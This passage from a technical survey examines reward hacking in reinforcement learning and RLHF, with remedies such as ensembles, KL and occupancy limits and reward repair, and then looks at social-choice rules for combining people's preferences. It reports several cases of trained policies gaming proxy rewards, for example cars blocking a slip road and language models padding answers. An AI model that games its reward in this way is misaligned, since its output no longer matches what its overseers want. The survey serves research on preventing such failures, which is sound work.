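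Pan and colleagues trained policies on a proxy reward that penalises infections and severe restrictions but omits the political cost of restrictions, which their true reward includes. Policies with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average restriction stage low. They scored higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward, because they restricted people before there were many visible signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues warn could cause unrest. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill report a cruder result from the same omission, a policy that kept strict restrictions even when infection rates were low.

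In this simulator, a wrong weight did less harm than a missing term. When Pan and colleagues used a proxy that merely gave health too little weight, larger networks did not lose true reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* measured the damage from the missing term. A policy that imitated governments' real strategies earned a true reward of −12.26. Training on the proxy without any safeguard lowered this to −29.57, while training directly on the true reward raised it to −2.65. A good remedy should therefore improve on the imitating policy as well as prevent the fall to −29.57.

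### Stopping early

Stopping training early preserves the gains the policy made before the proxy and true rewards diverged, but an independent measure for deciding when to stop is harder to find than it seems. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated trained language models with both a larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the proxies, and PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences. The evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more over-optimisation. If the county trained its reward model on half of its residents' answers and used the other half to decide when to stop, it could likewise miss any mistake common to both halves.

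New judgements avoid part of this problem, but small samples are slow to reveal a gradual decline. If 100 residents each compare the latest policy with the previous one, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the decline could continue for several rounds before anyone noticed.

Past progress is also a poor guide to later performance. For four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested, true reward dropped suddenly in policy networks above a certain size. These drops matter most to a county that replaces its program with a more capable one. Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in an Atari game, where the true reward at first moved with the proxy but worsened as training continued. Stopping training early cannot make up for a term missing from the reward. If a lockdown policy is never penalized for political cost, no stage of training will push it to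 limit that cost.

### Pessimistic scores from several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, several of them together should be harder to exploit than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained groups of five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points, and combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

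$$\text{score} = \text{average} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose five models score a plan that parks ambulances at motorway junctions 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13, and score a more ordinary plan 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The junction plan has the higher average, 5 against 4.4, because one model overrates it. Comparing the lowest scores instead favours the ordinary plan, by 4 to 2. Penalising disagreement by subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, with $\lambda = 0.5$, also favours the ordinary plan, by 4.3 to −3.2.

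Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a gold model in place of human raters, and theirs had 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they gave a quarter of the pairs the wrong label, because human raters disagree about that often. Best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 candidates showed no over-optimisation under either pessimistic rule. Averaging failed when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

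Under PPO, pessimism alone only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, and that penalty also lowered the final gold score considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models for every task. The medium-sized reward models were all about 69% accurate on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Yet two reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

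This suggests that an ensemble works better if its members differ from the beginning. For the largest models, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. Summaries chosen by an ensemble whose members shared a language model won 87.3% of the time, and those chosen by a single reward model won 85.3%. A larger reward model judged all the comparisons.

Even the more varied ensembles fail to prevent some faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models had learned to favour these features, so a pessimistic rule had no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain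 that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well in close cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

For the county, five reward models fitted to the same misleading recordings would all reward a program for merging separate emergency calls. The models in an ensemble also need a common zero point, which comparisons don't provide. If one model scored every plan 100 points lower than the others, its score would always be the lowest and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a total of zero.

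Some ensembles need fewer computing resources than a set of separate reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single network three output layers and reports gold scores similar to those from three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to save resources, including averaging the internal weights of several models. These methods probably offer less protection than separate models, since Eisenstein's results suggest that models with more in common share more errors.

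### Discarding irrelevant detail

A reward model can also exploit less if it retains less. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model first compresses each answer $X$ into an internal summary $Z$, and then scores the summary. Training balances two quantities:

$$\text{maximise}\quad I(Z; Y) - c\, I(X; Z)$$

Here $Y$ is the rater's choice, $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $c$ sets how strongly the model compresses. The summary should keep what helps predict choices and discard the rest. A model scoring dispatch nights might discard the typeface on the recorded screen if it did not affect residents' choices.

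Miao and colleagues also found that, across four language models and 15 datasets, the compressed summaries of answers that exploited the reward lay far from those of the starting policy's answers. They therefore penalise that distance during training. This penalty allows more freedom than a KL penalty on every word, because a policy can change its wording without changing the summary much. To decide when to stop training, they propose measuring the share of answers so unusual that the starting policy would produce similar ones less than 1% of the time.

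The method cannot remove a misleading feature that did predict people's choices. If residents preferred nights with a short list of open calls, the length of that list belongs in the summary, even though a program can shorten it by merging calls. The alarm has a different weakness. It responds to unusual behaviour, which may be an improvement, so a dispatch program that found a better place to station crews could also trigger it. The evidence also depends partly on another model's judgement, because GPT-4 identified the exploitative answers in the study.

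### Limiting which situations a policy visits

The KL penalty used for language models compares the probabilities of actions. In a task with many steps, this can miss most of the harm because small changes add up. Suppose there are five lockdown stages, and current practice raises the stage on 10% of days and lowers it on another 10%, with no effect if the stage is already at that end of the scale. In the long run, each stage applies a fifth of the time. If a new policy raises the stage on 15% of days and lowers it on 5%, the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.026 nats a day, but the strictest stage applies 67% of the time in the long run.

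Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the situations a policy visits. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\mu$, the share of time it spends in each situation, or in each combination of situation and action, with later steps discounted. They compare two policies by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{\mu_{\text{new}}^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1$$

In the lockdown example, this is about 1.5 if every day counts equally. The divergence rises steeply when the new policy spends a lot of time in situations that the reference policy rarely reached, which is where a proxy is least trustworthy.

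Their theorem expresses gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, a policy that gains 0.4 on the proxy at a divergence of 0.25 must gain at least 0.125 in true reward. If it gains 0.5 at a divergence of 1, the lower bound is −0.125, so the theorem can't rule out a loss. The formula also determines how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the same theory, notes that the policy should stay closer to the reference policy when the correlation is weak.

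There is no simple formula for the occupancy measure of a neural network policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations from the reference policy's, and calculate the penalty from its output. Besides lockdowns, they tested the method on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetic, using a proxy that favoured low cost over health. They also tested it on self-driving cars joining a motorway, using a proxy that rewarded average speed. Without safeguards, the cars blocked the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving. The table shows median true rewards from five training runs.

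| Policy | Lockdowns | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −12.26 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no safeguard | −29.57 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| Proxy, best limit on actions | −12.20 | −73.4 | −1.29 |
| Proxy, best limit on situations | −10.24 | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 | −0.93 |

Limiting actions prevented the damage in all three tasks but brought no real improvement for lockdowns or insulin. Limiting situations closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward for insulin and traffic, but only 21% for lockdowns. This kind of limit keeps the lockdown policy close to what governments did, and the best policies may be far from that.

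The results also make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each one. A county couldn't do this, nor could it calculate the theoretical strength without knowing $\rho$. One version of the method was unstable in the traffic task, with a respectable median of −1.34 thousand but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand across the five runs.

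### Fresh comparisons between training rounds

Limits don't correct a flawed reward, but new comparisons can. After each round of training, the county could show residents what the new policy does, add their answers to the old ones and fit the reward again. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training for this reason. However, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill found that more answers sometimes led to worse policies, and a small game shows why.

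A simulated robot has to water every tomato plant on a grid, and it earns true reward the first time it reaches each one. The researchers learned a reward function from scratch by asking for comparisons between the pairs of runs on which several reward models disagreed most. After about 1,800 comparisons, runs that visited more tomato squares had always been preferred to runs that visited fewer. The learned function therefore gave the robot reward whenever it was on a tomato square, so the policy stayed on a single one. Performance rose and fell as they collected more comparisons.

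Starting from a written reward did not solve the problem by itself. In this game, the robot also gets the written reward for standing at a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. One method corrected this reward using comparisons between runs of the current policy. All of these runs headed for the sprinkler, and the preferred ones passed a few more tomatoes on the way. The correction increased the reward for that route, and the policy never explored the rest of the grid. New answers help much less when all the compared runs have the same fault.

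### Repairing the written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill propose Preference-Based Reward Repair, which uses a reference policy to supply the missing contrast. For lockdowns, the reference policy is trained to imitate strategies that governments used during the pandemic. The method first trains a policy on the written reward. Raters then compare runs of this policy with runs of the reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction $g$, which is added to the written reward at each step. The method then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the cycle.

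The correction minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{written}} + g) \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, applied to the corrected reward. The $\lambda_1$ term applies to pairs that the written reward already ranked as the raters did, and discourages correcting either run. The $\lambda_2$ term applies to pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly, and discourages correcting the preferred run, so the easiest way to fit the raters' answer is to lower the score of the run they rejected. Both weights shrink as agreeing pairs accumulate, so the raters' answers can eventually override the assumptions behind these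 terms.

Four invented lockdown plans show why lowering scores is useful:

| Plan | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 10 | 1 |
| Early, then relaxed | 8 | 7 |
| Reference policy | 4 | 5 |
| Local restrictions only | 3 | 9 |

The first policy chooses strict restrictions throughout, and raters prefer the reference policy. If the computer fits this answer by raising the reference policy's score above the strict policy's 10, the next policy will copy the reference. If it instead lowers the strict policy's score below the reference's 4, this single comparison is enough to make the next policy try early restrictions, which are better than both.

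The table also shows how the method can stop too soon. Raters prefer early restrictions to the reference policy, and the written reward also ranks them higher, so the method makes no further changes to it. The policy never tries local restrictions, which are the best plan, because the written reward underrates them. The researchers give a similar example and describe a version that explores more widely when it is uncertain. They prove bounds on its losses, but their main experiments use the simpler version. For the simpler version, they prove that once retraining no longer changes the policy, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that raters never make mistakes, judge runs by regret, and compare every run that either policy could produce.

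### Results in four simulated tasks

The researchers tested the method on lockdowns, insulin, traffic and the tomato game. In each round they took $k$ runs from each of the two policies and compared every run from one with every run from the other, which gives $k^2$ comparisons.

| Task | Runs from each policy per round | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns | 79 | 6,241 |
| Insulin | 39 | 1,521 |
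| Traffic | 19 | 361 |
| Tomatoes | 19 | 361 |

The main results average three independent training runs, or seeds. After two rounds of corrections, Preference-Based Reward Repair did much better than learning a reward from scratch in every task except traffic, where the two performed about equally. It also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. Given enough comparisons, learning from scratch sometimes caught up, but its results were much less stable. The researchers later added six seeds, mostly with fewer rounds. Across all nine seeds, repair did significantly better than every other method that learned from comparisons in at least one round of each task except traffic. None of those methods did significantly better than repair once the comparisons had begun.

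Repair also did better than training on the uncorrected reward with the best of Laidlaw's limits, even though the researchers had used the true reward to tune those limits. Removing both additional loss terms made the results worse and less stable in all four tasks.

A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a good one, presumably because its runs still differed from those of the faulty policy. But the written reward had to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random reward in the tomato game, the method failed to recover good behaviour.

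A simulated rater answered all of these comparisons. Its answers were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model using each run's true reward, so they reflected everything that mattered and contained only random errors. In the tomato game, slightly noisier answers made no difference, but performance fell when the researchers made them much noisier, reducing accuracy from 90% to 75% on a given pair. The researchers didn't test shared, systematic mistakes.

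The number of comparisons would also be a serious burden. A single lockdown round involves 6,241 pairs of simulated epidemics, which would take a person 104 hours to compare at one minute per pair. These pairs come from only 158 separate runs, however, so ranking the runs might be quicker.

A repaired reward is still a proxy. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, results stayed the same or improved for traffic and lockdowns, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, so the method includes early stopping.

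### When there is no single true reward

Each of these experiments uses one formula, the true reward, to define a good policy. In the simulator, an early lockdown that keeps both hospital use and average restrictions low counts as reward hacking only because the researchers included political cost in the true reward. A doctor might consider the same policy a success, and a shopkeeper might think the penalty for political cost was still too small.

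In the insulin task, the choice of true reward changes which policies count as failures. Pan and colleagues treat a measure of the patient's health risk as the proxy, which is flawed because it ignores the cost of treatment. *Correlated Proxies* and the study of reward repair treat health as the true reward and the proxy's concern for cost as its flaw. They would therefore count a policy that spends freely to keep the patient healthy as a success, while Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure.

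With real residents, the method would repair whatever most of them disliked. The next policy would drop a strict lockdown if 60% of residents preferred the reference policy to it, but keep it if only 40% did. The written reward is the same in both cases, so whether it needs repair depends on which residents the county asks.

An ensemble wouldn't reveal the division either. Five reward models fitted to the pooled answers would all learn the 60–40 split, and their close agreement would look like certainty. The county could instead fit one model to each group of residents and use the lowest score. That would protect the least satisfied group, but choosing to do so is a decision about fairness and has little to do with model error.

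Limits on situations raise the same difficulty, because the correlation $\rho$ can differ between groups. If the written reward has a correlation of 0.8 with what shopkeepers want and 0.3 with what nurses want, the theorem requires a penalty about 1.6 times as strong for the nurses. A penalty set for the shopkeepers would leave the nurses without the theorem's protection. The stronger penalty would cover both groups, but it would also keep the policy closer to existing practice, which the nurses in particular may want to change.

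## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

A county that fits one reward model to everybody's answers settles their disagreements by a fixed rule, even if nobody chose that rule. Researchers can identify the rule and find alternatives using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what social choice theory has contributed to RLHF.

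### Votes without strengths

Suppose 60% of residents prefer plan A to plan B by 1 unit of benefit, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units. If everyone always picks the plan they prefer, 60% of the answers favour A. The Bradley-Terry model matches that share when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But among 100 residents, A's supporters would gain 60 units in total from getting their plan, and B's supporters would gain 200. The fitted gap depends only on the share of answers favouring A, so it would still be 0.41 if the minority preferred B by 500 units.

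If residents sometimes choose the option they like less, and do so more often when their preference is weak, their answers carry some information about preference strength. If each resident follows the Bradley-Terry curve, the mild majority choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority choose B more than 99% of the time. Only 44% of the answers then favour A, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.24. But the curve flattens out for strong preferences, so the answers only partly reflect their strength. If the majority preferred A by 2 units instead of 1, the fitted reward would favour A by 0.12, even though the total strength of preference would still be greater for B, at 200 units against 120.

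Adding up units in this way assumes that one unit means the same for everyone. People's choices cannot confirm this, even if they are consistent. If the county divided the minority's units by ten, B's total would fall to 20 and A would win, even though every resident would still answer every question the same way. The county could instead rescale the rewards so that each person's favourite plan scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0, but this treats the mild majority and the passionate minority as equally concerned, and A wins by 60 to 40. It could also ask what people would pay, but this gives more weight to the rich. Each of these methods depends on a view about how much one person's benefit should count against another's.

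Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example of the harm. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Students who depend on the grant lose far more than the others gain. The reward model never receives information about income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, and in the county it might be the district where a rater lives. They prove that, when hidden context affects people's choices, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. They also warn that a system that gives extreme preferences their full weight might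 cater to the people with the most extreme views.

### Pooled fitting as a Borda count

With three or more options, pooling can also rank one option above another that most voters prefer. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two, and beats C by the same margin. But pooling all the voters' pairwise choices gives B seven wins, A six and C two. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores B about 0.31 above A.

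Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens when pooled answers cover every pair equally often and each option can receive any score. The fitted rewards then rank the options by their share of pairwise wins. Voting theorists know this rule as the Borda count, in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the next gets one, and so on. The reason is that, at the best fit, the model predicts the correct number of wins for every option $a$:

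$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left-hand side grows with the reward $r(a)$, so an option with more wins must have a higher reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation goes back to Zermelo, and several people later rediscovered it.

A reasonable defence of the Borda count is that B is the broader compromise, since all five voters rank it first or second, whereas two rank A last. Critics reply that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

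A more practical problem is that the result depends on which other options the county includes. Both groups rank C immediately behind B, so C might be plan B with one ambulance parked in a slightly worse place. Without C, the fitted reward would be 0.41 higher for A than for B. Adding a plan that nobody puts first changes the winner from A to B, and an official who wanted B could submit several such variants. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide which plans count as close.

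Developers sometimes take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, treating the minority's answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so taking the majority vote first changes the winner from B to A.

### A reward that everyone rejects

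The Borda result assumes that every option can have its own score. A linear reward is a weighted sum, so changing one weight alters many scores at once, and the outcome can be worse than under any ordinary voting rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Ge and colleagues, examines two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one option to another, the preferred option must rank higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the final ranking must do so too. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted with the usual loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate Pareto optimality. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that such a reward can also violate pairwise majority consistency.

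An invented case shows how. Suppose 60% of residents give a minute off the county's average wait five times as much weight as a minute off the far district's wait, and 40% give it half as much. The county collects equal numbers of answers about three changes:

| Proposed change | In favour |
|---|---|
| Average wait 30 seconds shorter, far district's wait 1 minute longer | 60% |
| Average wait 3 minutes shorter, far district's wait 3 minutes longer | 60% |
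| Both waits 1 second shorter | 100% |

The best-fitting reward falls by about 0.24 for each minute cut from the average wait and by 0.39 for each minute cut from the far district's wait, so a policy trained on it would make everyone wait longer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger trade should split people more unevenly than a smaller one, but here both trades split them 60 to 40, and only negative weights can fit this pattern. The unanimous answers barely affect the fit because the change is so small.

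The county could prevent this failure by ruling out negative weights, since everyone agrees that shorter waits are better. Ge and colleagues propose a more general remedy, a linear rule based on Copeland's that satisfies both axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that linear rewards and Pareto optimality are more realistic for systems that judge options by a few written principles than for those that combine the judgements of many people.

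### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted by the public, and to make answers to factual questions more accurate because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. But social choice theory doesn't single out one rule. In their example, 23 voters rank three options from best to worst: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. With these rankings, plurality voting picks B, instant-runoff voting picks A and the Borda count picks C.

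| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Adds up points for each place in the rankings | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places, then counts again | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Follows the majority on each pair, but drops the narrowest result if there is a cycle | B, C, A |

Each rule produces a different winner. Although every voter's ranking is consistent, majorities also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking can match all three majority preferences.

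Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies all of the following conditions. A rule must turn any combination of individual rankings into a complete, consistent collective ranking, and it must respect unanimous preferences. It must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. The Borda count violates independence: in the five-voter example, adding C changed the order of A and B. Conitzer and colleagues say that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes generally requires relaxing independence.

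This leaves the county many options. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two plans, for which majority voting meets all the conditions. It also doesn't apply if the disagreement is simple enough. For example, suppose residents disagree only about the weight $w$ on the far district's wait, and each resident likes a weight less the further it is from her own ideal. The median of their ideal weights then beats or ties with every other weight in a majority vote. The county could also avoid the theorem's limits by using numerical ratings, but only if it is willing to compare one person's points with another's.

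A county can also choose by lottery instead of breaking a cycle at an arbitrary point. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that no option or other lottery is expected to beat the lottery in a majority comparison. In Conitzer's example, it selects A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always selects it. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. It fits a model of people's pairwise preferences, then trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. Varied answers to a disputed question may be desirable in a chatbot, but an ambulance service would have to explain to two callers in the same situation why chance gave one of them a longer wait.

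### How much benefit a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit is at risk when a policy learns from comparisons alone. They assume that each person's benefit from any option lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone follows their own Bradley-Terry curve. The distortion of a method is the highest possible average benefit divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. Let $k$ measure how reliably people choose, so that a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 with probability $1/(1+e^{-k})$. If each person answers one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

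$$D = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

At $k = 5$, people choose the better of these two options 99.3% of the time and $D$ is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average, even with unlimited answers. At $k = 1$, they choose the better option only 73% of the time, but $D$ falls to 1.08. The guarantee is worse with more reliable raters because they make fewer informative mistakes.

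Suppose that $k = 5$ and that about 20% of residents value plan X at 1 and every other plan at 0. Everyone else values X at 0 and every other plan at 0.1. The answers to every comparison between two plans then split evenly, so they give no reason to prefer any plan. But X's average benefit is 0.20, about two and a half times the 0.08 of every other plan.

Nash learning achieves distortion $D$, the best possible guarantee. The pooled reward can do worse, but without a KL penalty its distortion never exceeds $D^2$, which is about 6.4 at $k = 5$. When there is a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, this bound no longer holds, and the distortion can grow exponentially with $k$.

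The cause is a mismatch between the plans people compare and the plans the policy can use. Suppose 3% of residents value plan Y at 1 and plans X and Z at 0, while 97% value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. If almost all the comparisons involve Z, the scores of X and Y depend on how often each beats Z. Y beats Z in 3.6% of their comparisons and X beats Z in 3.2%, so Y receives the higher reward, although 71% of residents would choose X over Y if asked directly. This does no harm if the county can adopt Z. But if current practice almost never follows Z, the limit rules Z out and training moves the policy towards Y, which has an average benefit of 0.03, against 0.19 for X. A county should therefore ask residents mostly about plans it could adopt.

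These are worst cases, and real disagreements may be much milder. The scale from 0 to 1 also assumes an answer to the question of units, because it caps how much any one person's benefit can count. A resident whose life depends on a short wait can outweigh someone with a trivial preference, but can't outweigh two people who each have the full unit at stake.

Asking each person more questions would help more than asking more people. Halpern and colleagues report that, with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two options looks the same as one split between strong opposing camps. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each is, provided the records show which answers came from the same person. The county could then use any rule it liked to combine the judgements. Response times may also provide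 some evidence of how strongly people feel.

### Detecting and separating different rewards

A county needs to know how much people's rewards differ before keeping them separate. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a range of possible scores. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters judged some chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version of the model explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two kinds of judgement without labels. The drop showed that the raters had applied different standards.

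A cautious system could use the lowest plausible score for each answer. In a test with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot on these rewards. With only two plans, the method would provide little information, because a 60–40 split could result from a small difference between the plans and little disagreement, or a large difference and a lot of disagreement.

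If the county records who gave each answer, it can fit a reward to each person or group. This shows where they disagree and keeps a large group's answers from outweighing a small group's, but each reward is fitted to fewer answers. The county also still needs a way to combine the rewards into a single policy because it has one fleet of ambulances, whereas a chatbot could follow a different reward for each user.

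### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy to make the reward of the worst-off group as high as possible. They first sort raters into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their answers, refitting each model to its group, and repeating. In each round of policy training, they find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and update the policy in that group's favour. The strongest argument for this rule is that a large group can't outvote a small one indefinitely.

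The experiments show that pooling judgements can serve a minority badly. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 72% for the larger group and fell to 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 played all the raters, following written descriptions of their preferences.

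The evidence that the remedy works is weaker. On one dataset, the MaxMin policy's answers beat the original model's 58% of the time by the first group's standard and 56% by the second's. For a policy trained on the ten-to-one pool, the figures were 56% and 45%. But the test had only 50 prompts, too few to measure a difference of this size reliably, and GPT-4 also judged the answers. The researchers had specified in advance that there were two groups.

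Identifying the worst-off group requires a common zero point for the groups' rewards, which people's comparisons between plans don't supply. Suppose the county sets each group's reward to zero for the plan it likes less. The 60% then gain 1 from plan A, and the 40% gain 5 from plan B. The policy that maximises the lower of the two groups' averages follows A on five nights in six, which gives each group an average of 0.83. Following B every night would give an average of 2 across all residents. The rule favours the majority, despite its weaker preference, because its reward can never exceed 1. If the county instead measures how well off people are by their waiting times, the far district is worst off under both plans, and the rule selects plan B because that plan shortens the wait there.

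### A vote among individual models

WeBuildAI, a project that Lee and colleagues published in 2019, worked with a charity in Pittsburgh that passes donated food on to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of how they would allocate donations. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combined the rankings.

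In dispatch, a model of each participant could vote on every decision, giving all participants a say without keeping them awake all night. They could also inspect and correct their own models. However, rankings don't record how strongly people hold their preferences, and errors in the models lead to wrong votes. Voting on each decision separately also ignores earlier decisions. If 60% of the models always vote to keep a spare ambulance in town, the far district loses every time, even if nearly everyone thinks it should sometimes win. To avoid this, a county would need to have the models vote on whole nights or policies, or include past decisions in the models' input.

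### One reward for each value

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much it matters. Their method learns one shared reward for each value, such as speed or fairness. It also sorts people into groups, each with its own weights on the values and its own policy. It learns from people's judgements about which of two runs they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The aim is to find a small number of groups with clearly different weights that still predict their members' choices well.

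The main advantage is that people can see what they disagree about. Suppose 60% of residents would set the weight on the far district's wait, $w$, at 0.1 and 40% would set it at 0.4. The average is 0.22. At that weight, the earlier compromise plan, with waits of 7.5 and 13 minutes, beats both A and B. Both groups rank it second, and the council can explain how it chose. However, averaging weights is itself an aggregation rule, whereas the research leaves each group with its own policy, and its tests used artificial societies.

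The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. This is reasonable for the length of a wait but doubtful for fairness, because one resident may think fairness means equal waits and another may think it means sending help first to whoever is sickest. A study of how people understand respect gives further reason to doubt the assumption.

### Rewards from reflective dialogue

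*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a language model to help people work out what they value. The system shows a person a varied selection of recordings and asks for a judgement and a reason for each. It then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. An earlier version of the study, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives an example in which a simulated farm worker picks apples among its neighbours. If a participant seems to think that respect means staying in one's own orchard, the system asks whether picking up litter or stealing apples should matter too. The system next asks about the recordings it is least sure of. A language model given the whole conversation then serves as that person's reward function.

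In the first of two experiments, 21 participants judged whether the farm worker behaved respectfully. They relied on 12 features between them, and only two participants used the same set. After correcting for unequal numbers of yes and no answers, the dialogue system matched their later judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective questions. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels also reached 59%. One trained on everyone's labels reached 48%, about the same as guessing.

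The second experiment had nine participants and used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. Reflection again raised accuracy, from 53% to 65%. But a plain network trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79%, and pooling everyone's labels gave 77%, because these participants agreed more. The dialogue took about 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels would take about seven minutes at the participants' labelling pace.

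Dialogue therefore seems most useful when people mean different things by the same word, as they might by "fair" in fair dispatching. It also produces reasons that a council could discuss. However, all the participants came from one university, and several changed their definitions after seeing the system's suggestions. They may have come to understand their values better or simply adopted the suggestions. Blair and colleagues leave open how to combine the resulting rewards.

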